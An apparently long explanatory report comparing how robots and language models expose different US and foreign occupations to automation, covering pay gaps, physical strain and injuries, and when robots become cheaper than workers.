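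Staffing can change more abruptly. Suppose a warehouse employs one person to pack parts and keep the records. If a robot does the packing or a language model keeps the records, the firm still needs someone for the other task. If it uses both, it might not need anyone. The stockroom clerk's employer might still need the clerk even with both machines, because someone has to be at the counter.

An average of task scores can't distinguish between these two workplaces, and neither can ROE or AIOE. Adding ROE and AIOE together would lose more information, because a high score on one tends to cancel a low score on the other. To predict how a job will change, an employer needs to know which tasks have to stay together and whether a person must be present for any of them.

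### Different places

Robots and language models also affect different parts of the United States. Sartor and colleagues report that 18% of workers are in industries with high robot exposure and 43% in industries with high AI exposure. In New York City, 62% of workers are in industries with low robot exposure and 58% in industries with high AI exposure. Washington, Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area are similar. About a quarter of workers in Indiana and Kentucky are in industries with high robot exposure, twice the share in New York State.

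The gap between 18% and 43% mainly reflects which industries are large, so it doesn't show that AI can do more work than robots. An industry's exposure counts as "high" if it is more than half a standard deviation above the industry average, which gives small industries as much weight as large ones. If scores followed a bell curve and every industry had the same number of workers, about 31% of workers would be in highly exposed industries for either technology. But many Americans work in offices and schools, and few work in logging or coal mining. The employment data are from 2019, so they miss any later growth in warehousing and delivery.

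### Other countries

In *Assessing AI and Robotics Exposure in the New Zealand Labour Market*, written for the country's central bank, Ball had ten language models score occupations for exposure to AI, to robots and to both together. This method uses neither ability weights nor a list of tasks. Machinery operators and labourers were the most exposed to robots and had low exposure to AI. Professional, managerial and administrative jobs had the highest AI exposure. This third kind of measure therefore shows the same broad split, although the language models may simply have repeated a contrast common in their training data.

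The ten models' assessments agreed more about robots than about AI. Ball takes this as a sign that the automation of mental work is harder to assess. Another possible reason is that job titles make it obvious which jobs are physical. Identifying forklift driving as physical work takes little knowledge of robots, but assessing an accountant's job requires judging how much of it a language model could do.

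About 30% of New Zealand workers have high combined exposure, and fewer than 5% have low combined exposure. A job might get a high combined score because one technology could do most of it, or because each could do a fair amount. The 30% figure therefore need not conflict with the American reversal, in which one measure is nearly the opposite of the other. Ball concludes that few occupations can avoid both technologies, which fits Anthropic's 80%.

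In poorer countries, the main alternative to a worker may be ordinary software that follows fixed rules, such as a payroll program, rather than a robot or a language model. Garg and colleagues assigned one main technology to each exposed task in their 124 economies. Ordinary software accounts for more than half of exposed tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones. Physical execution, the category closest to robots, accounts for about 5% in low-income countries and about 25% in high-income ones.

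Garg and colleagues assign each task only one main technology, so their results can't show how often robots and language models could both be used for the same task. They do record separately whether AI is central to the technology. For example, a warehouse robot that has learned to recognise objects counts as both physical execution and AI, while an older machine that repeats one programmed movement counts only as physical execution. AI is central to the technology for about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest.

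American exposure scores are a poor substitute for local ones. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the ratings are for tasks that count as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. Clerical jobs are exposed even in low-income countries, while factory and machine-operating jobs become more exposed as countries get richer and firms have more equipment. American scores would therefore exaggerate the exposure of machine operators in poor countries, both in absolute terms and relative to clerks there.

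## How does pay differ between jobs exposed to robots and jobs exposed to language models?

In the United States, pay tends to be lower in jobs more exposed to robots and higher in jobs more exposed to language models. Anthropic found that workers exposed to robots are also more likely to be men and to have less education. The ability scores show the same pattern. Sartor and colleagues sorted occupations by each characteristic in the table, divided them into 20 equal-sized groups and averaged the ROE scores in each group.

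| Characteristic of the occupation | Rank correlation with ROE | Average ROE in the lowest group | Average ROE in the highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wage | −0.42 | +0.23 | −0.65 |
| Share of women | −0.55 | +1.11 | −0.48 |
| Required education | −0.71 | +0.85 | −1.22 |
| Weight on creative abilities | −0.85 | +1.29 | −1.07 |

The link with creative abilities is the strongest but the least informative, because the measure of creative abilities uses the same O\*NET ability weights as ROE. The measures of the other three characteristics don't use those weights.

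Pay is a weak predictor of how exposed a job is to robots. It accounts for only 18% of the variation in the ROE ranking, compared with 30% for the share of women and about 50% for education. These percentages are the squares of each factor's rank correlation with ROE.

Anthropic compared workers in the top quarter of observed exposure to language models with the 30% who had none. The exposed group earned 47% more on average and was 16 percentage points more likely to be female. Graduate degrees were nearly four times as common in the exposed group, at 17.4% compared with 4.5%. The survey data come from August to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have caused these differences.

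The 47% gap compares the most exposed workers with the unexposed, leaving out almost half of all workers. The unexposed group also includes many low-paid service jobs. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) measured exposure by each task's share of conversations with Claude. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* summarizes the results and describes the overall link between exposure and income as only slightly positive.

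Education explains only part of the higher pay in jobs exposed to AI. Pew Research Center (2023) found that among college graduates, those most exposed to AI earned $41 an hour in 2022, while those least exposed earned $26.

### Why education predicts robot exposure better than pay does

Unless the wage data leave out many exposed jobs, robot exposure must stay level or even rise over much of the pay scale before it falls. The average ROE score is zero by construction, whereas a steady fall from +0.23 in the lowest-paid group to −0.65 in the highest-paid would give an average of about −0.21.

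Well-paid physical jobs could explain why ROE correlates less strongly with pay (−0.42) than with education (−0.71). Airline pilots and crane operators are both in ROE's top 20. Crane operators fit this explanation better because they can earn good money without much formal education, while pilots usually have degrees and so are exceptions to the education pattern as well as the pay pattern. Moving one occupation among 774 changes a rank correlation by less than 0.01, so it would take many jobs like crane operator to produce the gap.

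Jobs in the building and repair trades are among the most exposed to robots, and they pay nearly as much as the average job although few of the workers have a college degree. Autor and Thompson (2025) report in *Expertise* that in 1980 only 4% of construction workers and mechanics had a degree, compared with 20% of all workers, but they typically earned about 14% more than average. Their figures imply that by 2018 about 7% had a degree, compared with 36% of all workers, and that their pay had fallen slightly below average.

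Robots are less suited to some low-paid jobs, which also weakens the link between ROE and pay. Telemarketers rank 772nd out of 774 on ROE, and healthcare support jobs are average. In 1980, health-service workers were about as likely to have degrees as construction workers and mechanics, but earned roughly 44% less. This may be partly because many of these care jobs employ mostly women, who earn less than men with similar education. ROE is highest in jobs with few women, where pay tends to be better for a given level of education.

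Tradespeople may also earn more because their work takes knowledge that people learn outside college. Autor and Thompson measure this expertise from the words in task descriptions from O\*NET and an older government dictionary of jobs. A task counts as more expert if its description uses rare words that occur mainly in particular fields. Reinstalling plumbing, electrical and rigging connections scores high, and making beds scores very low. In 1980, construction workers and mechanics scored an average of 0.69 standard deviations above the typical worker, while professionals scored an average of 0.09 above.

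In lecture slides from 2026, also titled *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson show that this measure predicts pay even among occupations with similar education. In 2018, an extra standard deviation of expertise went with about 19% higher pay. A trade could score high merely because its tools have unusual names, but the measure is still better evidence than exists for three other possible explanations, danger, unions and licences, which Sartor and colleagues did not test.

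Loggers, fishers and tree trimmers are all in ROE's top 20. Employers may have to pay more to fill such dangerous jobs, but dangerous work doesn't always pay well. In 1980, workers in farming and mining, both dangerous industries, typically earned about 42% less than average.

Unions and licences can raise pay in physical jobs such as rail work and crane operation, which weakens the link between robot exposure and low pay. They can also strengthen that link by raising pay in jobs with little robot exposure, since many teachers belong to unions and lawyers need licences, so the overall effect could go either way. Researchers could test this by comparing occupations with similar injury rates, union membership and licensing rules. If differences in these factors explain the weak link, robot exposure should be more strongly correlated with low pay among those occupations.

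### Counting workers or counting wages

Because pay differs so much between exposed and unexposed jobs, an economy's total exposure depends on whether researchers measure it as a share of work or of wages. Suppose a firm employs the stockroom clerk at $20 an hour and an accountant at $60 an hour, and both work the same number of hours. Robots can do half of the clerk's work and none of the accountant's. Language models can speed up 20% of the clerk's work and 70% of the accountant's.

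| | Share of working time | Share of the wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to robots | (50% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 25% | $10 ÷ $80 = 12.5% |
| Exposed to language models | (20% + 70%) ÷ 2 = 45% | ($4 + $42) ÷ $80 = 57.5% |

Weighting each hour of work by its wage halves the firm's exposure to robots and raises its exposure to language models, because an hour of the accountant's time then counts three times as much as an hour of the clerk's.

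Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, made this comparison for the United States. They used O\*NET's survey of how often workers do each task to estimate what share of an occupation's work each task makes up. They then divided the occupation's employment and total pay among its tasks by those shares, and sorted the tasks by their Eloundou labels.

| Label | Share of work | Share of the wage bill |
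|---|---|---|
| E0: not exposed | 42.9% | 33.6% |
| E1: a language model alone could halve the time | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| E2: software built on a model could halve the time | 42.0% | 51.2% |
| E1 and E2 together | 57.0% | 66.3% |

Bouquet and Sheffi summarise their result as 52% of the wage bill and 42% of employment, but these figures cover only E2. The total for language models is about 66% of the wage bill and 57% of employment.

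The whole pay difference comes from E2, the work that a chatbot could speed up only with extra software. This work pays about 22% more than average, and most of it is non-routine. Work that a chatbot could speed up by itself has average pay, and about two-thirds of it consists of routine mental tasks. When E2 is given its usual half weight, 36% of work and 41% of wages are exposed, a gap roughly half as large as when E2 is counted in full. The strength of the apparent link between exposure and high pay therefore depends on how much weight researchers give to software that mostly didn't exist in 2023.

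The method has two weaknesses. O\*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes, so a quick daily check can count for more than a report that takes a week each quarter. Bouquet and Sheffi also value every task in a job at the same hourly rate. When a lawyer files a travel claim, they value that work at the lawyer's rate, although the firm could pay someone else much less to do it if the task were easy to hand over.

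The number of workers is the better measure for a government planning retraining, because each worker needs one place on a course, whatever their pay. Wages are more useful for estimating how much employers might save. Anthropic's figure of 34% for robots is a share of working hours, and the share of wages is presumably smaller. If those hours paid 20% less than the average hour, they would make up 27% of wages. Employers also have less reason to buy a robot when wages are low.

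### Will robots widen pay gaps and language models narrow them?

These patterns might suggest that robots will hurt low-paid workers and widen pay gaps, while language models will hurt well-paid workers and narrow them. Liu et al. (2025) offer serious support for the second half. They studied almost two centuries of technological change and found that throughout the twentieth century it raised demand for occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. They then used a model of the economy to explore how AI might affect employment, and it predicted that AI would instead favour occupations with less education, lower pay and more men.

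Smith (2026) reports in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* that men's employment has grown faster than women's in the jobs most exposed to AI. Workers without a bachelor's degree account for much of the difference. Because the finding concerns men and women in the same exposed occupations, it is not clear evidence of the predicted reversal, in which Liu et al. expect demand to shift from some occupations to others.

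Exposure alone doesn't determine whether a worker gains or loses. Equitable Growth reports that pay tends to be higher in jobs where people use AI to help with their work than in jobs where they have it do the work for them. The pay gap could widen if AI makes the higher-paid workers more productive. But the gap doesn't prove that using AI for help raises pay, because well-paid jobs may contain more work that people can't hand over completely.

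Language models can also change pay gaps between people with the same job. Steele and Cruz describe an experiment by Noy and Zhang, who gave ChatGPT to some of a group of 453 marketers and grant writers. Those with access wrote faster and better, and the weaker writers benefited most. If employers pay for the quality of the work, this should narrow the pay gap between strong and weak writers, but it would not help lower-paid workers in other jobs, such as cleaners.

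### Which tasks the machines take

Autor and Thompson argue that a job's pay depends on how much expertise its remaining tasks require. In their model, every worker in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines can't, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. If machines take over the expert tasks, more people can enter and pay falls. Automating the simple tasks makes the job more specialised, which reduces the number of people who can do it and raises pay.

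They illustrate this with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. Stock and inventory clerks lost some of their most expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. A measure that counted only automated tasks would not show this difference.

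The pattern also holds loosely across the 303 occupations in the data. A rise of one standard deviation in the expertise of a job's tasks predicts about 18% higher pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation predicts about 5% lower employment. But changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the variation in pay growth that remains after accounting for the other factors in the analysis, so the argument is more useful for predicting the likely direction of a change than its size.

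Taxi driving shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of expertise. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson explains that satellite navigation replaced drivers' knowledge of local streets, which led to lower wages and many more drivers. There were about three and a half times as many taxi drivers in 2018 as in 1980, and most of that growth came after 2000. But ride-hailing apps such as Uber spread during the same period and made it easier both to order a taxi and to become a driver, so navigation can't account for all of the growth.

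### A lorry driver and a programmer

Lorry drivers rank seventh on ROE, and computer programmers have the highest observed exposure to language models. Suppose each job has four tasks, with invented expertise scores from 0 to 10. The driver's tasks are motorway driving (3), driving in towns and reversing into loading bays (7), securing loads (4) and unloading (2). The programmer's tasks are writing routine code (4), designing systems (9), tracing difficult faults (7) and finding out what clients need (4).

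| Job | What machines take over | Average expertise of the remaining tasks | Hardest remaining task | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry driver | Nothing | 4.0 | 7 | |
| Lorry driver | Motorway driving | 4.3 | 7 | Fewer drivers, higher pay |
| Lorry driver | All driving | 3.0 | 4 | More people qualify, lower pay |
| Programmer | Nothing | 6.0 | 9 | |
| Programmer | Routine code | 6.7 | 9 | Fewer programmers, higher pay |
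| Programmer | All three technical tasks | 4.0 | 4 | More people qualify, lower pay |

Either technology could raise or lower pay in the jobs exposed to it. A robot that drives only on motorways would raise the pay of drivers, whose job requires little education, and narrow the gap with office workers. A language model that writes only routine code would raise the pay of programmers, who already earn well, and widen the gap. If exposure always lowered pay, robots would widen the gap and language models would narrow it.

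Better machines could then reverse the effect. If a model can also design the system and find the faults, someone who can explain what a client wants may be able to do the job without years of training. Steele and Cruz cite Agrawal and colleagues' argument that AI can reduce inequality by opening skilled work to more people. They add that this depends on employers still needing those people.

That condition may not hold for the lorry driver. If the lorry drives itself, nobody has to travel with it, and warehouse staff can unload it. The driver's job would then disappear instead of becoming easier to enter. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that four occupations in their data, including telephone operators, shrank so much that they don't fit the model.

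Another reason to be cautious about applying the argument to drivers is that, in Autor and Thompson's slides, differences in measured expertise predict pay well among production workers but hardly at all among transport workers. Lorry drivers' pay may depend more on long hours away from home, or on how many people hold the right licence, than on how specialised their tasks are.

Licensing rules can also limit entry to a job after its expert tasks have been automated. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the expertise a job requires can depend on licensing as well as on technology. If the law still required a full lorry licence to supervise a self-driving lorry, few new people could enter the job, and pay might not fall. The same would be true if only a qualified lawyer could sign a document that a language model had written.

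### Workers outside the exposed jobs

Pay gaps also depend on where displaced workers go. In Autor and Thompson's model, people with more expertise can take jobs that need less, but not the other way round. If language models displaced accountants, some of them might apply for clerical work, and clerks might then look for jobs in shops. The extra competition could lower shop workers' pay even if no language model can do their tasks. Autor and Thompson cite evidence of this from earlier automation, when workers who lost routine jobs mainly pushed down the pay of people with less education. Language models could therefore reduce accountants' pay without narrowing the gap between accountants and shop workers.

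Robots raise a different problem for the model, which assumes that every job includes some simple tasks that machines can't do. These tasks provide work for people whose expertise has lost its value. Autor and Thompson give boxing lightweight items as an example of a task that nearly anyone can perform, but packing jobs are among the most exposed on the Anthropic index. Cheap packing robots would leave packers with no expert tasks to concentrate on and fewer simple jobs to move to. Robots would then widen pay gaps, as the naive reading predicts, and might harm the lowest-paid workers even more than that reading implies.

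A rise in average pay can also hide losses. Thompson points out that when automation leaves a smaller, more expert workforce, employers can often adjust by not replacing people who leave. The remaining workers earn more, which raises the occupation's average pay. That average excludes the people who would otherwise have started there, some of whom may end up in worse-paid jobs or without work.

Wage comparisons also leave out the income of business owners. If a firm replaces a well-paid analyst with a language model, the gap between its highest and lowest wages may shrink, but some of the money it paid the analyst now goes to its shareholders or to the company that sells the model. Overall income inequality could therefore rise even if wage inequality falls.

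## Are the jobs exposed to robots the physically hardest ones?

Jobs exposed to robots are more physical than other jobs, but they aren't always the most tiring or dangerous. Bus drivers do physical work without much exertion. Fallers, who cut down trees, do exhausting and dangerous work. Hand sewers need dexterity but little strength. All three are among the 20 occupations with the highest ROE scores, so workers can't tell from a high score whether a robot would save them from back injuries.

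In most of those 20 occupations, people drive vehicles or operate heavy machines. Engines already supply most of the strength for work such as lifting and digging, so robots would take over the steering.

### Control counts for more than strength

ROE scores an ability by adding up how closely it relates to each of 16 robot capabilities. Abilities people need for exhausting work get low scores.

| What the ability is for | Ability | Relatedness to robots |
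|---|---|---|
| Judging position and distance | Spatial orientation | 11.75 |
| | Depth perception | 8.35 |
| Controlling movement | Control precision | 7.39 |
| | Manual dexterity | 7.00 |
| | Arm-hand steadiness | 6.76 |
| Strength and endurance | Dynamic strength (repeated effort) | 5.09 |
| | Static strength (lifting and pushing) | 3.51 |
| | Stamina | 2.08 |
| | Trunk strength | 2.08 |
| | Explosive strength (jumping and throwing) | 1.79 |

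The five strength and endurance abilities have an average score of 2.9, half the 5.8 average for the ten abilities that O\*NET classes as psychomotor. Part of the gap arises because each ability's score is the sum of its matches with all the capabilities. Strength matters for lifting and carrying but hardly at all for planning a route, and a perfect match with lifting adds only 1 to a total that could reach 16.

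Because an occupation's score is an average, a job that needs more of a low-scoring ability gets a lower score. The packer compared earlier with the stockroom clerk had a raw score of 5.4, mostly from manual dexterity. If the firm starts selling heavier parts and the job comes to need stamina as much as dexterity, with a weight of 0.40 for each, the work gets physically harder but the score falls to 4.0. A plain count of physical abilities, which treats stamina and dexterity alike, shows exposure to robots rising instead, because the physical share of the job goes from 73% to 84%.

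Sartor and colleagues find the same effect among dancers and fitness trainers, who rank lower on ROE than on the plain count. ROE ranks them lower only because it gives little weight to strength and stamina, which also lowers the score of someone who carries sacks of cement. The lower ranks look sensible for dancers and trainers because people usually pay to watch or train with another person, but ROE does not take this into account.

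### How the wording of the question matters

The language model rated each ability by how far using a robot capability would "involve directly engaging with or responding to" it. O\*NET defines stamina as the ability to exert yourself for long periods without getting out of breath, and trunk strength as the use of the abdominal and lower back muscles. A person needs both abilities to carry sacks all day, but a robot doing the same work has no lungs or back muscles, so a low rating for both is reasonable even though the robot could take over the work.

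The wording of O\*NET's definitions doesn't explain all of the low scores. The definition of dynamic strength includes resistance to muscle fatigue, which is as irrelevant to a machine as the definition of stamina, yet dynamic strength scores more than twice as high as stamina. Static strength scores lower than dynamic strength, even though it covers lifting, pushing, pulling and carrying, which robots plainly do. The ratings therefore seem inconsistent about strength as well as narrow.

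Danger and discomfort have even less influence, because none of the 52 abilities measures them. The instructions to the model included an example in which grasping and exposure to extreme cold are unrelated and score 0. That score is correct for grasping itself, but Rivière and Denain point out that robots can work without breaks, heating or light, and in places that are unsafe for people. Robots may have their greatest advantage over people in a frozen-food warehouse, and ROE does not measure this advantage.

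Two of the model's four roles, the occupational therapist and the safety inspector, were meant to account for physical strain and hazards. They probably made so little difference because all four roles answered the same question, which included an instruction to consider only the functional relationship.

A measure could instead score each ability by whether a robot could do the part of the job for which a person needs it. Stamina would then score much higher. Most occupations would probably keep roughly the same rank, because the plain count already gives stamina full weight and still ranks jobs much as ROE does. The change would matter most for jobs that need a lot of strength and little precision.

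### The physical work that robots leave to people

On Anthropic's task-based index, the physical tasks that robots can't do in any setting take up 12% of US working time. These tasks vary in how strenuous they are. Turning a heavy patient in bed can hurt a nurse's back, while changing a dressing takes little effort. Both require the nurse's hands to adjust to a patient who moves and feels pain.

Lifting is easier for a machine because motors can supply the force and most heavy loads are simple to hold. A full cardboard box has flat sides, keeps its shape, and isn't damaged if the machine grips it slightly too hard. Boston Dynamics' Stretch can therefore unload heavy boxes, apparently faster than people can.

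A soft object changes shape when a robot touches it, so the robot has to keep estimating where the object is and how hard to press. A humanoid made by Figure moves cardboard boxes quickly and roughly, but it handles plastic packages more gently and spreads them out so a scanner can read their barcodes. A ByteDance robot that threads shoelaces succeeds 83% of the time and takes about five times as long as a person. It can safely try again after a miss, but a nurse who misses a vein with a needle hurts the patient.

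Variety makes handling even harder. Rivière and Denain's examples include a dishwasher that is nearly full instead of nearly empty, and food that has dried onto a plate. Neither takes much strength to deal with, but each may require movements the robot hasn't practised. Patients vary even more, and a nurse often learns how firmly to hold someone by watching their face or asking. Choi reports that one barrier to automation in Anthropic's analysis is the lack of humanlike skill in handling objects.

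ROE doesn't capture this difference in difficulty, because it treats manual dexterity as equally related to grasping an object and to working with soft materials. This makes sense for a measure of relatedness, but it means ROE doesn't distinguish the dexterity needed to move boxes from the dexterity needed to dress wounds.

Building work is also strenuous, and robots have taken on only parts of it. Specialised machines demolish walls, lay bricks and survey sites, but sites keep changing, which makes the whole job hard to automate. If robots continue to improve fastest in warehouses and factories, hard physical work could become more concentrated in care, construction and repairs.

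### Robots and injuries at work

Most of the evidence on workers' health comes from studies of industrial robots. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) combines injury data from individual US workplaces with a measure of robot exposure for each commuting zone, an area where most residents also work. This measure reflects the adoption of industrial robots, whereas ROE and the Anthropic index concern what robots could do.

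An increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year. In a 2020 version of the paper, Gihleb and colleagues put the reduction at about 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing. If the 1.2 and the 16% describe the same effect, the usual rate was about 7.5 injuries per 100 workers a year. The researchers found no effect in sectors less exposed to industrial robots. This supports their explanation, because a general improvement in safety would probably have reduced injuries in those sectors too.

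An injury rate can fall without anyone's job becoming safer. Suppose a factory has 20 press operators, who suffer four injuries a year between them, and 80 other workers, who also suffer four. The rate is 8 injuries per 100 workers. If the factory lays off the press operators and replaces them with robots, the remaining 80 workers still have four injuries a year, but the rate falls to 5 per 100.

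German data that follow the same people over time help with this problem. Using these data, Gihleb and colleagues found that a one standard deviation change in a person's robot exposure reduced the physical intensity of the job by 4% and disability by 5%. These effects are modest, but they suggest that robots made work lighter for individuals as well as changing who was in the workforce. Industrial robots also improved workplace safety in Chinese cities, according to an article on the economics website VoxDev that describes research by Luo et al. (2025). According to the same article, the decline in injuries and health complaints in the United States was particularly clear among low-skilled workers.

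The results for mental health are less encouraging. In the United States, mental health problems and deaths related to drugs or alcohol increased significantly in commuting zones more exposed to robots. In Germany, Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect on mental health or on satisfaction with work and life.

One possible reason for the difference is that the American figures cover everyone in an area, including people who have lost their jobs. Laid-off press operators can no longer be injured at the factory, but their depression or drinking would still count in the area's figures. German workers may also have had better job protection. Another possible reason is that robots change how safe people feel at work, which Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* mentions alongside the direct health risks. The area figures can't settle the question, because they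 don't show whether the people who died had ever worked near a robot.

These studies may also be a poor guide to newer robots. Factories usually keep industrial robots away from people, but a care robot would have to touch them. A robot that misreads its surroundings, as in the simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, could cause accidents that a fence around a welding arm prevents.

### When the robot sets the pace

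The reduction in injuries may not extend to warehouses, since it came mainly from manufacturing. Warehouse robots can also change the strain on people without removing it. Suppose the stockroom clerk packs 30 orders an hour and spends half the time walking between shelves. If a robot brings the shelves over instead, the clerk can pack 60 orders an hour. At one lift per order, the clerk would then repeat the same movement 480 times in an eight-hour shift, up from 240.

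The outcome depends on the target the firm sets. If the firm still asked for 30 orders an hour, the same robot would make the job much easier. A study that recorded only whether a warehouse had robots could therefore find more injuries at one company and fewer at another.

A robot's speed also affects the people who work alongside it. Most robots are slower than people, so those people will often have to wait. Stretch is an exception, and the people who sort its boxes at the other end of the conveyor may have to hurry to keep up. Amazon's Vulcan leaves people the items it can't handle. If those items make up more of a person's job, the average lift may become more awkward even as the number of lifts falls.

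### Older workers and people with physical limits

Whether a person with a weak back can do a job depends on its most physically demanding task. If the stockroom clerk must sometimes lift 25 kilograms, someone who can safely lift only 10 can't take the job, however light the rest of it is. Expertise works similarly in Autor and Thompson's model, where the hardest remaining task determines who has enough of it to do the job.

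A robot that lifts everything over 10 kilograms would open the clerk's job to someone who cannot lift that much. If the robot instead packed the small parts and left the heavy crates, the job would become harder for that person, because they would lose the only part they could do. Either robot might take over tasks that fill half of the clerk's time, so the job could get the same exposure score in both cases.

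Robots could remove light jobs before heavy ones. This could be a serious problem for older workers, who often move to lighter duties as their strength declines. For example, someone injured on a building site might take a job packing lightweight goods. Packing is among the jobs most exposed to robots, while building work is much harder to automate.

Collaborative robots are more promising because they divide a task between a machine and a person. A robot might hold a heavy door panel in place while an experienced fitter connects the wiring. Jacobs argues that new robotic technologies could improve working conditions as well as productivity. The 5% fall in disability in the German data is consistent with this, although that figure is for industrial robots and isn't broken down by age.

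### Does hardship pay disappear with the hardship?

Economists expect employers to pay extra for dangerous or exhausting work, because workers would otherwise take easier jobs at the same wage. If a robot removes the hardship, the extra pay should disappear.

Suppose a sawmill pays $20 an hour for safe jobs and needs ten people to work beside the saw. It has to offer all ten $23 to get the tenth person to accept, though some of the others would have accepted $21. A robot then takes over the sawing, and all ten move to safe jobs at $20. The tenth worker is no worse off, because the extra $3 just made up for the danger. A worker who would have accepted $21 loses $3 in pay and gains safety worth $1 to them. In this simple theory, none of the ten gains from the safer work, and the mill keeps whatever it saves after paying for the robot.

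The theory assumes that the workers understood the risk and could have found another job. If they had little choice, their wages may have included no danger pay, and a safer job at the same wage would be a clear gain. Farm work is dangerous and poorly paid, which is a reason to doubt that employers always pay for danger, although workers' education also affects their wages.

The injury estimates give a rough idea of such an exchange. If pay fell by 30 cents an hour, a full-time worker would lose about $600 a year, and 100 workers would lose about $60,000. If those 100 workers had 1.2 fewer injuries, they would give up about $50,000 in pay for each injury avoided. Whether that price is high depends on the severity of the injuries, which could range from a cut finger to the loss of a hand.

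Pay can also change because the remaining work needs more or less skill. A tree faller who switches to operating a harvesting machine faces less danger but has to learn to use the machine, so the wage could rise even without danger pay. To separate the effect of danger from the effect of skill, researchers would need to follow workers whose injury risk fell while their tasks still required the same skills.

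### Why desk work is different

Language models would barely change the physical hardship of most jobs exposed to them. Anthropic notes that researchers treat jobs people can do entirely from home as more exposed than jobs such as teaching. Desk work can strain the eyes, wrists and back, but an accountant who uses a model to draft reports still sits at the same desk, perhaps typing less and reading more.

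Language models therefore can't reduce injuries in these jobs by much, but they might affect mental health. If the harm in American commuting zones came from lost jobs rather than from working near robots, office workers who lost their jobs to language models could suffer the same way.

A language model could even increase the strain of jobs that combine desk work with physical work. Suppose a nurse spends two hours of an eight-hour shift on notes and six with patients. If a model halves the time spent on notes and the hospital fills the free hour with more patients, the nurse spends seven hours with patients, 17% more than before, and has one hour less to sit down.

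## When does a robot cost less than a worker?

Anthropic estimates that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of US job tasks, measured by working time, although they can do 34% in some setting. In a workforce of 150 million, 0.3% is roughly the working time of 450,000 people.

The cost of rebuilding workplaces can't fully explain this gap. Robots can do 11% of all work without any rebuilding, and people would still be cheaper for 97% of that work even if it included every task where robots are cost-competitive.

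The share is also low because it covers only work that people still do. Many employers installed robots long ago where they were clearly cheaper, as in much of the welding in car factories, and the share doesn't count the work those robots took over.

### What the estimate includes

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimated what it would cost per year for robots to do as much work as one person. According to Nakamura (2026), in the Japanese news report *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, they counted purchase and installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. In outline:

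annual cost = robots needed to match one worker × (purchase and installation ÷ years of use + yearly running costs)

Suppose a packing robot costs $100,000 to buy and install, lasts five years, and needs $12,000 a year for maintenance, power and supervision. Its total cost averages $32,000 a year. If it works as fast as a packer who costs the firm $49,000 a year, it saves the firm $17,000 a year. If it works half as fast for the same hours, the firm needs two robots to replace the packer, and they cost $64,000 a year, $15,000 more than the packer.

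Like the exposure ratings, these cost estimates depend partly on Claude's judgement, and in some cases Legate-Yang and Massenkoff used similar tasks to infer what a robot could do.

### Packers, dishwashers and welders

Anthropic's examples show how little exposure reveals about cost.

| Occupation | Work robots can do | Cost of matching a worker's output |
|---|---|---|
| Packers | 97% | About $45,400 a year, against $49,000 for the worker |
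| Dishwashers | 100% | More than three times the worker's cost |
| Welders | The welding, but less of the work around it | About five times the worker's cost |

A packing robot saves $3,600 a year, or 7%. If the robot cost 8% more than estimated, a human packer would be cheaper. The national total is only 0.3%, so an error of this size in one large occupation could change it noticeably.

Robots also can't do the last 3% of a packer's work, which comes to a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. A warehouse with 30 packers could give those hours to one person. A firm with a single packer would have to find someone else to do that work, and could easily lose the $3,600.

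Dishwashers are even more exposed than packers, but robots are far too expensive for the job. Restaurants already have machines that do the washing, so much of the remaining work is presumably scraping, loading and stacking, which require a robot to handle objects of many shapes.

The cost estimate for welders depends on the tasks they do besides welding. Choi reports that a robot with a camera and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the quality of the work. Automating all of these tasks costs about five times as much as employing the welder.

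The fivefold cost applies to replacing the welder, so a machine that does only the welding might still pay for itself. If a welder costs $70,000 a year and spends 40% of the time welding, the machine is worth up to $28,000 a year, provided the firm has other work for the welder.

### How 0.3% becomes 10%

Anthropic expects the cost-competitive share to reach 10% in about 40 years if robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year. Prices would then be about 30% of today's level (0.97⁴⁰).

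| Robot prices compared with today | Cost-competitive share of working time | Years at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8% | 7 |
| 30% | 10% | 40 |

The first 20% cut in robot prices adds only half a percentage point to the share of work for which robots are cost-competitive, because robots cost far more than people for most tasks. Once prices have fallen to 30% of today's level, robots would be cost-competitive for 10 of the 34 percentage points of work they can do today. If all of a robot's costs fall along with its price, it would break even by then if it now costs up to 3.4 times as much as a worker. For the other 24 points, a robot must therefore cost more than 3.4 times as much as a worker today.

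On the same assumption, a robot that costs three times as much as a worker would break even after 36 years. A robot that replaces a dishwasher would therefore take at least that long. One that replaces a welder, at five times the welder's cost, would take about 53 years.

A faster fall would bring these dates much closer.

| Yearly fall in robot prices | Years until prices reach 30% of today's | Years until a robot at five times a worker's cost breaks even |
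|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40 | 53 |
| 5% | 24 | 31 |
| 10% | 12 | 15 |
| 20% | 5 | 7 |

Nakamura points out that Legate-Yang and Massenkoff held wages and the content of jobs fixed. If wages instead rose by 1% a year, robots would take about 30 years, rather than 40, to reach the same cost relative to workers.

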